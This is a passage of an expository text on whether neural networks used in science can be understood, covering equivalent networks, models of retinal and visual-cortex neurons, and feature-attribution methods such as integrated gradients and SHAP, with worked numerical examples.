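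These changes are a nuisance more than a deep problem. An analyst can rescale every neuron to a standard size and sort the neurons by their weights, after which all four rows look alike. But two networks can also compute the same function by different routes. For inputs that are never negative,

2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

is also the distance between x₁ and x₂. At (1, 3), for instance, it gives 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. It has three hidden neurons, two of which merely copy the inputs, and no swapping or scaling turns it into the original.

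In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, including one that learned to place items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that kept its outputs correct but made the hidden layer's responses to the items form the shape of an elephant when plotted. So a striking pattern inside a network may reveal nothing about the task. Requiring accuracy on new data, or tolerance of noisy inputs, did not rule out such patterns.

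Braun and colleagues found that networks that withstand small errors in their weights must represent the items in a way that reflects the task, and their simulations of nonlinear networks agreed. The table suggests why. At (3, 1), adding 0.01 to the first neuron's outgoing weight changes the original network's output by 0.02, but it changes the scaled network's output by 0.2, because scaling by 10 raises the neuron's value from 2 to 20. Errors in the incoming weights matter less after scaling, but not nearly enough to make up for this. A scientist who wants to learn from a network's insides therefore has a reason to prefer one that tolerates such errors. This doesn't address the separate problem that several models with different functions may fit the data equally well.

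### Concepts without names

*Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* separates the complexity of networks from their lack of internal representations that people can read. The second problem can arise in a single neuron. Suppose that one neuron in a network for predicting school grades computes

ReLU(4 + 0.6 × days absent − 0.3 × hours of study − 0.9 × Portuguese grade).

For a student with four days of absence, five hours of study and a Portuguese grade of 12, the sum is −5.9 and the neuron gives 0. For a student with 20 days of absence, one hour of study and a grade of 8, the neuron gives 8.5. Laura, the researcher in the school example, can follow this arithmetic easily. She might call the quantity "disengagement", but the name could mislead her, since a diligent student who missed 20 days through illness may also get a high value.

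Søgaard argues that such quantities aren't a problem in themselves, because scientists combine variables all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is density times volume. But physicists find mass useful because it appears in many laws and they know how it behaves in each. Laura knows of no other use for her neuron's output. She can calculate it, but until she has studied it she can't use it to reason about students. The problem is worse in a large network, which may contain thousands of such quantities and combine them further in later layers.

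### What the network has learned from the data

In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge distinguishes two ways in which neural networks are opaque. The first concerns how the model works, including what its parts do and how it produces an output. The second concerns what information it has learned from the data. Large computer simulations are often opaque in the first way, but Boge argues that the second is new with AI.

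A simulation of the metal rod, for example, might divide it into a thousand segments and update the temperature of each one a million times. Nobody could follow a billion updates, but each one applies the same rule, which moves a segment's temperature towards the average of its neighbours' temperatures. The modeller wrote that rule from what physicists know about heat, and can say without running the program that warming one end will gradually warm the rest.

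A climate simulation is hard to follow because many kinds of process in it affect one another, and modellers adjust parts of it to make it work. Some adjustments rest on false assumptions. To cure an instability in a 1950s simulation of the global atmosphere, modellers assumed that air conserves its kinetic energy, although some of that energy turns into heat. They may not have been able to trace all the effects of this assumption, but they knew what they had assumed and why, and others could criticise it. By contrast, when a neural network uses a regularity in its training data, it may be that nobody knows what the regularity is.

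Physicists can sometimes find out which quantities a network uses. Boge describes an experiment in which Chang and colleagues (2018) trained networks to separate collisions that produced a new kind of particle from ordinary ones. They then reweighted the data to erase the information about one physical quantity and checked whether the network could still tell the collisions apart. For one version of the particle, it no longer could once they erased the particle's mass. For another version, they also had to erase a quantity that depends on the directions of the outgoing particles. The networks had evidently been using these quantities, though nobody had programmed them to.

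The physicists learned this without examining any weights, which supports Boge's view that the two dimensions are separate. They knew which quantities were worth erasing because they had simulated the new particle themselves, an advantage they would lack in a real search. If a network picked out collisions that no existing theory predicts, they might not have the concept they needed to test.

Søgaard doubts that any of this is unique to neural networks, since other learning methods also produce large models whose workings nobody specified. This seems right. A random forest can exploit a pattern its users never suspected, so the second dimension applies to machine learning in general. But deep networks may have more of it. In another test on simulated collisions, physicists trained several kinds of model on basic measurements, such as the momenta of particles, and then added quantities usually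 derived from them. The added quantities greatly improved shallow networks and collections of decision trees but improved deep networks only slightly, presumably because the deep networks had already learned something equivalent.

### Whether more parts explain less

Biologists often explain a phenomenon with a mechanistic model, which shows how parts interact to produce it. Ratti and López-Rubio (2018), in *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning*, argue that such a model explains less the more components it has. One of their examples is how bacteria defend themselves against viruses. A restriction enzyme cuts DNA wherever certain sequences occur, and a modification enzyme protects the bacterium's own DNA by marking those sequences in it. A biologist who understands this can predict that blocking the modification enzyme will cause the bacterium to destroy its own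 DNA.

Such predictions become harder as a model grows. Ratti and López-Rubio cite the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who found that people work out how a mechanical system moves from a diagram one part at a time, and that they understand some parts less well as they take in others. They argue that machine learning favors models with more parts. Their main example is PARADIGM, a program that predicts which genetic pathways are disrupted in a cancer patient. It represents genes and other parts of the cell as points in a graph, each activated, normal or deactivated, and it may predict better as the graph grows. They conclude that no biologist could reassemble a mechanism from the hundreds of components in such a model.

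PARADIGM is not a neural network, and every node in its graph stands for something biologists already know. If its size is enough to prevent explanation, a neural network with as many unlabeled parts should be even harder to explain. But their own example shows that adding a component can also make a model explain more. A model with only the restriction enzyme would imply that bacteria cut up their own DNA, and the modification enzyme is needed to explain why they survive.

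A system with very many parts can also be easy to understand. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but physicists summarise their behaviour with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording point out that this works because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past states soon stop affecting them. They doubt that the same approach will work for brains, in which each cell may be unique. The number of parts therefore seems to make a system hard to understand mainly when the parts differ from one another and interact in irregular ways.

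In 2021, López-Rubio and Ratti made the stronger claim that biologists who want the best performance from machine learning "cannot even in principle elaborate fully-fledged mechanistic explanations" (quoted in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*). The limits of working memory do not show that such explanations are impossible in principle, because biologists can draw diagrams, run simulations and group components into larger units. Whether a good grouping exists depends on the mechanism. The 2018 argument does show that even an accurate list of relevant components is not yet an explanation.

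### What better tools could remove

Better tools could in principle remove every difficulty in understanding a network that uses a thousand neurons to compute a distance, because the function itself is simple. A program can already put equivalent weights into a standard form. Other tools might find the short description of the function that the weights leave implicit, or locate an unfamiliar quantity and show when it is large. Scientists would still have to work out what the quantity means, but they have learned new concepts before.

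Some of a network's parameters are also unnecessary. Søgaard reports that certain methods can delete 19 out of every 20 parameters with only a small loss of performance. A network of a million parameters would still have 50,000 left, far too many to survey. If those parameters are there because the phenomenon has thousands of irregular interactions, making the model short would mean leaving out some of the interactions, and the model would predict less well.

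Lillicrap and Kording illustrate this with tic-tac-toe and Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, and they argue that any small number of rules would leave out a lot that matters. They expect the same of image recognition, because the visible world is full of arbitrary detail. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and often have a child or a clown holding them. In 2019 they noted that researchers could not readily compress networks for recognising everyday images to fewer than about 100,000 parameters.

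But this described what researchers had managed and didn't prove that nobody could do better, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet find a compact description. A scientist who fails to find one for a particular network can't tell from the failure alone whether the phenomenon is too complex or the tools are too weak. One partial check is to train a similar network on data from a known short formula. If the tools can't recover that formula, their failure on the real network is little evidence that the phenomenon is too complex.

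## Models of neurons: accuracy against intelligibility

Neuroscientists have modelled some neurons first with short hand-written formulas and later with neural networks, so their field can show what scientists gain and lose by switching. Chirimuuta applies the qualitative prediction test to both kinds of model and concludes that the more accurate ones will always be harder to understand.

An encoding model predicts a neuron's activity from the image an animal or person sees, or from the movement they intend. A decoder estimates the image or movement from recorded activity. Engineers need decoders for brain-machine interfaces, which let a patient steer a cursor or a robotic arm through electrodes in the motor cortex, an area of the brain that controls movement.

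### Decoding movement

In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published a decoder called the population vector algorithm. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and that its firing rate depends on the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. The decoder adds up the neurons' preferred directions, giving each a weight that depends on how fast that neuron is firing.

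Suppose, with invented numbers, that four neurons each fire 20 times a second at rest, 30 times for a movement in their preferred direction and 10 times for the opposite movement. If someone intends to move to the right at 37° above the horizontal, the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions is about 0.8 for the neuron that prefers "right" and 0.6 for the one that prefers "up".

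| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Difference from rest | Vote (rightward, upward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 8 | (8, 0) |
| Up | 26 | 6 | (0, 6) |
| Left | 12 | −8 | (8, 0) |
| Down | 14 | −6 | (0, 6) |

The votes add up to (16, 12), which points 37° above the horizontal, as intended. A researcher can see without any calculation that faster firing in the "up" neuron would turn the movement upwards.

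The algorithm also assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, which is false. Adding a second neuron that prefers "right" would make the sum (24, 12), and the decoded movement would point only 27° above the horizontal. This bias does little harm when a person uses the decoder in real time, presumably because they see the cursor veer and correct for it. Chirimuuta calls the algorithm "highly intelligible, representationally inaccurate but surprisingly useful", and researchers relied on decoders of this kind for nearly three decades.

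Recordings from neurons are noisy, which makes the cursor jitter. In 2006, Wu and colleagues reduced the jitter with a Kalman filter, which combines the evidence from the neurons with an expectation based on the movement so far. In simplified form,

new estimate = expected velocity + K × (velocity indicated by the neurons − expected velocity),

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller the noisier the recordings are. If the filter expects 10 centimetres per second, the neurons indicate 16 and K is 0.25, the estimate is 11.5. The relation between firing and movement is still linear, so an engineer can still tell which way a change in firing will push the cursor.

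In 2012, David Sussillo and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to turn neural activity into movement, without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself, which lets it retain information about earlier inputs. Users reached their targets faster with the network than with a Kalman filter. In 2016 the group compared a recurrent network with the best Kalman filter of the time, and the network was faster, more accurate and less affected by changes in the neurons from day to day. One reason is that a linear decoder such as the Kalman filter, when trained on months of recordings, must fit a single set of coefficients to all of them, whereas a recurrent network can learn several relations between firing and movement.

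According to Chirimuuta, the builders of such a network cannot say even roughly how firing rates vary with intended velocity, whereas the population vector algorithm gives a simple relation between firing and movement.

### From spots of light to photographs

Models of vision developed in much the same way. The simplest, the linear-nonlinear model, takes a weighted sum of the light falling on different parts of a neuron's receptive field, the area of the scene to which the neuron responds. Some weights are positive and others negative, and a fixed function turns the sum into a firing rate. If that function is a ReLU, the whole model is a single artificial neuron. With weights of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 on three neighbouring parts, a spot of brightness 10 on the middle part gives 10, but uniform light of brightness 10 gives −5 + 10 − 5 = 0. A researcher can therefore predict that the neuron will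 respond more strongly to small spots than to uniform light.

These models predict fairly well how cells in the retina and the primary visual cortex respond to dots and bars, but they fail on photographs. David Heeger's normalisation model of 1992 adds inhibition between neurons by dividing each neuron's drive, meaning its excitation by the image, by the combined drive of the group. A simplified version is

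response = own drive / (10 + sum of all the drives).

A neuron with a drive of 10 responds with 10/20 = 0.5 if its neighbours are silent, and with 10/40 = 0.25 if their drives add up to 20. Although this model is nonlinear, scientists can still use it to predict qualitatively that adding a pattern which excites only the neighbours will weaken the response. However, it did not solve the problem of predicting responses to photographs. Santiago Cadena and colleagues noted in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) that nobody had yet turned such ideas into a model that could predict the firing of these neurons beyond simple stimuli.

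Convolutional networks did much better. They apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. In 2016, Lane McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to 25 minutes of moving images. Even when they trained it only on white noise, like the snow on an untuned television, it predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which earlier models could not do. Cadena and colleagues then used convolutional networks to outperform the best earlier models of the primary visual cortex. The neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall, whom Chirimuuta quotes, welcomed the accuracy of such methods but added that "maybe you're giving up an intuition about what's going on".

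### Why Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to last

Chirimuuta starts from the fact that neurons in these areas compute complicated nonlinear functions. A model can predict their responses in natural conditions only if it approximates those functions. A network does this by learning a function that is also complicated and nonlinear, and that nobody has written down, so it lacks all four of Chirimuuta's sources of intelligibility. The older models have them only because they leave out most of what the neurons do.

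Chirimuuta expects the trade-off to remain even with better tools, because a network's equation, once written out in full, would have too many nonlinear terms to reason with. The equation also would not suggest a wiring diagram for that part of the brain, whereas the older models often do.

Chirimuuta accepts that some scientific models are both accurate and easy to understand. The argument for a trade-off applies where a system has many nonlinear dependencies that simple functions approximate badly, and where scientists want predictions outside controlled conditions. Medical research is one likely example. The older models might have been good enough if neuroscientists had only wanted to predict responses to dots and bars.

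Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, suggest that the contrast between the two kinds of model may be misleading. They agree that networks explained less than scientists would like, but say that any model of behaviour as complex as object recognition may have to be complex, and that a hand-built nonlinear model of that size would also be hard to understand. Their argument supports Chirimuuta's link between accuracy and difficulty, but attributes the difficulty to the brain's complexity rather than to machine learning.

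### Understanding the brain through a model

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that an accurate model may be harder to understand than a simple one. They deny that this matters in the way Chirimuuta thinks, because neuroscientists use models only to understand the brain, and how much they can learn from a model is different from how easy it is to understand.

Crook and Kästner give the example of a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob uses a model that adds two numbers, and understands it perfectly, but its predictions are poor. Alice has an accurate model with five terms. When calculating mentally, Alice sometimes mixes up the coefficients and always leaves out the fifth term, but still predicts the system better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that a partial grasp of an accurate model can give more understanding of the system than a complete grasp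 of an inaccurate one.

The example shows that this is possible, but its details make things easy for Alice. The calculation is a weighted sum, so leaving out one term changes the answer only by the size of that term. If the fifth factor instead decided whether the first raised or lowered the result, and was equally likely to take either value, Alice would get the direction of the first factor's effect wrong about half the time. Partial understanding of a network is therefore useful only if the network has parts that scientists can understand separately, and scientists have to take networks apart to find out whether it does.

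Crook and Kästner also argue that scientists rarely rely on one model, but combine several with experiments, diagrams and background knowledge, each of which limits how they interpret the rest. An accurate network could then suggest a hypothesis for them to test on the brain by other means. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, similarly treats understanding the phenomenon as the main goal, and warns that a preference for simple models may mislead scientists if the true explanation is complex.

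But a network cannot add to this common store until someone has learned something from it. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues point out in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that both the model and the way it maps onto the brain may need to be intelligible. Even a clear description of a network's parts would teach us little about the brain if those parts corresponded to nothing in it.

### Circuits from a retinal network

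The retina is the best place to check such a mapping, because its output neurons, the ganglion cells, are only a few steps from the light receptors. Researchers can also record separately from the interneurons in between, the bipolar and amacrine cells. In *Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues (2018) fitted models with two linear-nonlinear stages to 40 minutes of ganglion-cell responses. The two-stage models predicted the cells' spikes 53% better than single-stage models did, and had inner units that resembled bipolar cells.

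Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, went further with a three-layer convolutional network of the kind that Chirimuuta had cited as opaque. They trained it on the responses of salamander ganglion cells to 50 minutes of natural images, jittered to imitate small eye movements. Each of the first two layers had eight types of model cell, the smallest number that gave nearly the best performance, and each type was repeated across the visual field. The network's accuracy approached the limit set by the variability of the ganglion cells' responses to repeated showings of the same images.

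The researchers then compared the network's inner cells with interneurons recorded from other retinas, which were not used in training. Each recorded interneuron's best match in the network was about as close as its best match among the other recorded interneurons. This is good evidence that some parts of the network correspond to parts of the retina, but not that each layer corresponds to one class of cell.

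To find out how the network produced a response, the researchers calculated each inner cell's contribution from its activity and the output's sensitivity to it. They applied this method to a puzzling effect. When a regular series of flashes skips one, a ganglion cell fires strongly at about the time the missing flash was due. The network did the same, although its training included no series of flashes. Three types of inner cell contributed most, two that respond to dimming and one that responds to brightening. They built a much smaller model with only these three pathways, and it reproduced the main features of the effect.

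They also examined why ganglion cells respond sooner to a larger drop in brightness. In the network, a larger drop makes both excitation and inhibition start earlier. The inhibition, which arrives slightly after the excitation, also becomes stronger and cuts the response short, so the response peaks sooner. A scientist who knows this can predict, without running the network, that weakening the inhibition should make the timing depend less on the size of the drop. Chirimuuta said such networks do not allow this kind of prediction.

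The network initially failed to distinguish an object moving against its background from movement of the whole scene. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that this was because the training images contained no independently moving objects. They trained new networks on films of swimming fish, and these networks could make the distinction. Their prediction came from knowing the training data rather than from understanding the trained weights.

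### Shrinking a model of visual cortex

Neurons in V4, a middle stage of the visual cortex, respond to a much wider range of things, including curves, textures and colours. The most accurate models of these neurons have been very large. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) asked how small a model could be without losing much accuracy, in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*. Diamond reports for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that the work appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, but the figures here are from the 2023 version.

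They recorded V4 neurons in three monkeys over 44 sessions, using about 78,000 different images in all. They built a model with 60 million parameters, which combined many networks and took its input from ResNet50, an image-recognition network. They then had this large model predict responses to 12 million images and trained a small network to imitate it, a method called knowledge distillation. Finally, they removed filters that contributed little, stopping when performance had fallen by 5% relative to the large model. They did this separately for each neuron.

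The resulting compact models have roughly 12,000 parameters each, about 5,000 times fewer than the large model. On new recordings, the large model's median R² was 0.60, where 1 would mean predicting all the variation that is not noise. The compact models reached 0.55, and predictions based directly on ResNet50 reached 0.45. Most of the large model's parameters were therefore unnecessary for predicting any one neuron, but they were useful for finding the compact models, since a small network trained directly on the recordings reached only 0.11.

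Cowley and colleagues tested the compact models by using them to design images for later sessions. Images meant to excite a particular neuron made it fire about 2.5 times as much as ordinary images did. Hard-to-see changes to photographs also raised or lowered the responses as the models predicted.

They then analyzed one compact model, which responds to small dots. None of its early filters detects dots. In the third layer, four filters respond to the four curved corners of a dot, and two others respond to long edges and inhibit the output. When the dot is small, the signals from its corners overlap and add up, with little inhibition. The corner signals of a large dot are too far apart to add up, and its long edges cause strong inhibition. A tiny dot produces too little activity of any kind. From this description, a reader can predict that the response will rise and then fall as a dot grows.

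This is a clear success, but the researchers chose the neuron because its preference was obvious. The description also covers only part of what the model does. The model's third layer has 54 filters, and removing 40 of them leaves its preference for a certain dot size largely intact. Cowley and colleagues think those 40 probably do other things, such as deal with background textures. A scientist who knows only about the corners and edges could not predict how the neuron will respond to most photographs. Nor would a phrase like "prefers small dots" help anyone predict the effect of the barely visible changes to photographs.

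The mapping between model and brain is also less certain than in the retina. The experiments confirmed that the compact models predict what V4 neurons prefer, but this doesn't show that the brain detects dots by the same steps. The Braun study of equivalent networks showed that the same function can be computed in different ways. The description of the dot detector is therefore a hypothesis about V4 that further recordings could test.

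Results from the primary visual cortex suggest that V4 is not a special case. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (*A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, 2025) recorded more than 29,000 neurons in mice and found that networks with only two convolutional layers predicted the responses well. By fitting a separate model to each neuron, they could also shrink the second layer without losing accuracy. Their models predicted over 70% of the variation in the responses, and similar simplifications worked for monkeys.

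### Networks with one to four units

The most thoroughly interpreted networks predict choices instead of neural activity. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used data from monkeys, rats and mice that chose repeatedly between two actions. In the simplest task, one action was rewarded more often than the other, and from time to time their reward rates swapped without warning. Psychologists usually model such behaviour with short formulas in which the animal keeps a value for each action and updates it after every reward.

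The researchers trained recurrent networks on each animal's choices and compared them with more than 30 of these hand-written models. Networks with one to four units, the recurrent equivalent of neurons, predicted new choices better than the hand-written models and about as well as larger networks. The main drawback was that a small network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal before it outperformed the hand-written models. In one case, the researchers reduced this to 350 trials by first training a large network on many animals and then distilling it into a small one.

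With a single unit, the state of the network is one number, the animal's current preference. The researchers could plot how each outcome changes it and read the strategy off the graph. With two units, they drew a map with arrows showing where each outcome moves the state. For one monkey, the map showed that after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action moved towards the value of the other action, whereas in the standard formulas it usually decays towards zero.

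Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monkey gets no reward after choosing an action it values at 0.2 over one it values at 0.6, and that the chosen action's value moves halfway to its target. The usual rule lowers that value to 0.1, while the new rule raises it to 0.4. When Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to a standard formula, it predicted choices better than formulas with the usual rule and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This turned most of what the network had learned into a model a person could write down and reason with.

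But these tasks are very simple, and Ji-An and colleagues say they expected to need only a few units. People faced more complicated tasks, and networks with 5 to 20 units predicted best for them. The researchers could not draw the whole state of these larger networks, so they used linear approximations to summarise how it changed. Networks with two to four units were less accurate than the larger ones, but still did better than hand-written models with the same number of changing quantities.

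### What remains of the trade-off

Chirimuuta concludes that, if the argument is right, more accurate prediction in this field will not bring more understanding of the brain. The retinal network is a counterexample. It predicts natural responses better than older models did, and it has given neuroscientists a testable account of the missing-flash effect, which they could not satisfactorily explain before. Crook and Kästner seem to be right on this point.

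The weaker claim is still true. An accurate network is harder to understand as a whole than a linear-nonlinear model. Even a compact V4 model has thousands of parameters, and nobody could predict its behaviour by looking at its equation. But scientists instead looked for parts whose roles they could describe, such as the corner filters, and made predictions from those descriptions. Chirimuuta's argument about the written-out equation does not rule out this approach.

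The trade-off reappears when a simpler description replaces the network, because the description is easier to understand but less accurate. Three pathways account for the retina's response to a missing flash, but not for everything it does with a natural scene. For the monkey's choices, however, one new rule captured nearly all of the network's advantage, so little accuracy was lost by using the rule instead. The tasks probably explain the difference, since choosing between two actions gives an animal much less to respond to than a photograph does. Chirimuuta limited the argument to complex systems in natural conditions, which excludes the choice experiments.

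These studies greatly reduce the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility, but do not remove it. Models with thousands of parameters now reach accuracy that once seemed to require millions, and scientists can answer particular questions about a network that they cannot grasp as a whole. How far the trade-off can be reduced for V4 depends on how many of its neurons can be described as briefly as the dot detector. To find out, researchers would have to analyze the inner workings of compact models of randomly chosen neurons, and check how well the resulting descriptions alone predict the neurons' responses to new photographs.

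## Feature attribution: scoring the inputs

To explain the retina's response to a missing flash, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated how much each inner cell of their network contributed to it. Feature attribution applies the same idea to a network's inputs. It scores each input variable by how much it contributed to one output, such as the predicted yield of one field, and doesn't require examining the network's inner parts. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, call one such method, SHAP, by far the most widely used way of explaining models in science.

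An agronomist who sees that July rainfall has the highest score may conclude that the model would have predicted a different yield for a drier July. Whether the scores support this qualitative prediction depends on how the program calculates them.

### The gradient

The simplest score is the rate at which the output changes when one input rises slightly and the others stay the same. The list of these rates for all the inputs is the gradient:

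gradient = (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂, …).

At (3, 1), the two-input example outputs 2. If x₁ rises by a small amount h, the output becomes (3 + h) − 1 = 2 + h, so the rate for x₁ is 1. If x₂ rises by h, the output becomes 3 − (1 + h) = 2 − h, so the rate for x₂ is −1. The gradient is therefore (1, −1). For a large network, a program can calculate the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers, much as it does for the weights during training.

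The gradient correctly predicts the effects of small changes, for example that raising x₂ a little will lower the output. It is no longer reliable once x₂ passes 3. Raising x₂ from 1 to 6 increases the output from 2 to 3, which cannot be inferred from the gradient values 1 and −1.

The gradient can also miss an input that matters. Suppose a crop's growth rises with fertiliser up to one unit and then levels off, and a network computes this growth as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where x is the amount of fertiliser. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, although removing all the fertiliser would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this problem saturation.

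### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, deals with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline, which is meant to represent the absence of information. Common choices are a list of zeros or a black image. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the input variable has moved:

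IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

In the fertiliser example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from there to x = 3. Its average is 1/3, so the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

In the two-input example, x₁ is larger than x₂ along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient stays at (1, −1). The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 for x₁ and 1 × (−1) = −1 for x₂. They add up to 2, the difference between the output at (3, 1) and the output at the baseline. A method whose scores always add up to this difference is called complete.

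### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's gains among its members, and researchers later applied it to models by treating the inputs as the members. The program starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. It then averages these changes over all orders, of which the two-input example has only two.

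| Order | Change from switching x₁ | Change from switching x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | f(3, 0) − f(0, 0) = 3 | f(3, 1) − f(3, 0) = −1 |
| x₂ first | f(3, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 | f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 0 |

In general, let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

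φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before j.

Shapley values are also complete and again add up to 2 here, but they are (2, 0), whereas integrated gradients gave (3, −1). The Shapley value of x₂ is zero, even though raising x₂ from 1 to 2 halves the output, because its two contributions, −1 and 1, cancel. *Null importance* (2026) notes that this can happen whenever a Shapley value averages contributions of opposite sign.

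Supporters of Shapley values often cite a uniqueness theorem. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), no other attribution method has four particular properties. One of these is that an input that never affects the value gets a score of zero, but an input with a score of zero can still have an effect, as x₂ illustrates. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients instead. A scientist therefore cannot use the axioms to choose between scores without first deciding what the scores are for.

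Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. A network with 20 inputs has over a million sets to evaluate, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which includes practical ways to estimate the values from a sample of the sets. SHAP normally averages over a sample of recorded inputs, called the background data, instead of using a single baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that different background samples can give different scores for the same input to the same network.

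### What the scores are relative to

In the two-input example, the scores at (3, 1) depend heavily on whether the user picks (0, 0), (2, 2) or (4, 4) as the baseline. These seem equally good choices, since the output is 0 whenever the inputs are equal.

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, −1) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (4, 4) | (−1, 3) | (0, 2) |

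With the baseline (4, 4), integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 3, although raising x₂ slightly would lower the output. The score is positive because lowering x₂ from its baseline value of 4 to 1 increases the distance. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output.

The same is true of linear models. An input's SHAP score in a linear model is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In Laura's regression on school records, each day of absence lowers the predicted grade by 0.1. If students miss six days on average, a student who missed four gets a score of −0.1 × (4 − 6) = +0.2 for absence. Laura can still predict the effect of another absence, but only because she knows the coefficient.

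Without the coefficient, even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x₁ − x₂² at the input (16, 4), where raising x₂ lowers the output at a rate of 8. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average of x₂² is 13 and the Shapley value of x₂ is −16 + 13 = −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is 12, even though the model and the input are the same.

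When inputs are correlated, the scores also depend on how SHAP fills in missing inputs. Suppose the data contain only the points (0, 0) and (3, 1), equally often. The usual version of SHAP, called interventional, ignores the known inputs when it fills in the missing ones, so it runs the network on (3, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. The scores at (3, 1) are then (1, 0). A conditional version fills in only values that occur together with the known ones, and gives (0.5, 0.5). Both pairs of scores add up to 1, the difference between the output of 2 and the average output of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the interventional version as natural for finding faults in a model, but reports the objection that this version tests models on unrealistic inputs. The paper recommends naming the version whenever Shapley scores are published.

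Scientists also average the sizes of SHAP scores over many records and discard the inputs with low averages. This can remove an input that the model depends on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this by constructing a model in which such an input has a SHAP score of zero at every point where data occur. In the two-input example with the baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values for positive inputs give all the credit to the larger number. If x₁ is larger in every record, x₂ likewise always scores zero, even though the distance can't be computed without it.

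They fix this by shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores. The records (3, 1) and (6, 4) might become (3, 4) and (6, 1), and x₂ gets a score of 1 at (3, 4). They proved that after this shuffling, a low average score does mean that the input has little effect, even with KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation. Scientists can use this guarantee to decide which inputs to ignore, but not to learn what the remaining inputs do.

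### Scrambling the network

For images, programs often display the scores as a saliency map, in which pixels with high scores are bright. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the bird, people tend to take this as evidence that the network recognises birds from the pixels that show them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned.

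In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the layer nearest the output and working backwards. They did this to Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. A map that stays the same in either test can't explain what a properly trained network has learned.

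The gradient passed both tests, since its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed. This method calculates the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back. Its maps stayed the same however many layers had random weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image and involves no training.

Integrated gradients had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when they took the signs of the scores into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline survives because each score is a product that includes the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black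 baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero, whatever the network computes, so a white digit on a black background will show up in the map of any network.

The outcome of these tests depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps looked different for a random network. So guided backpropagation's maps can depend on what a network has learned.

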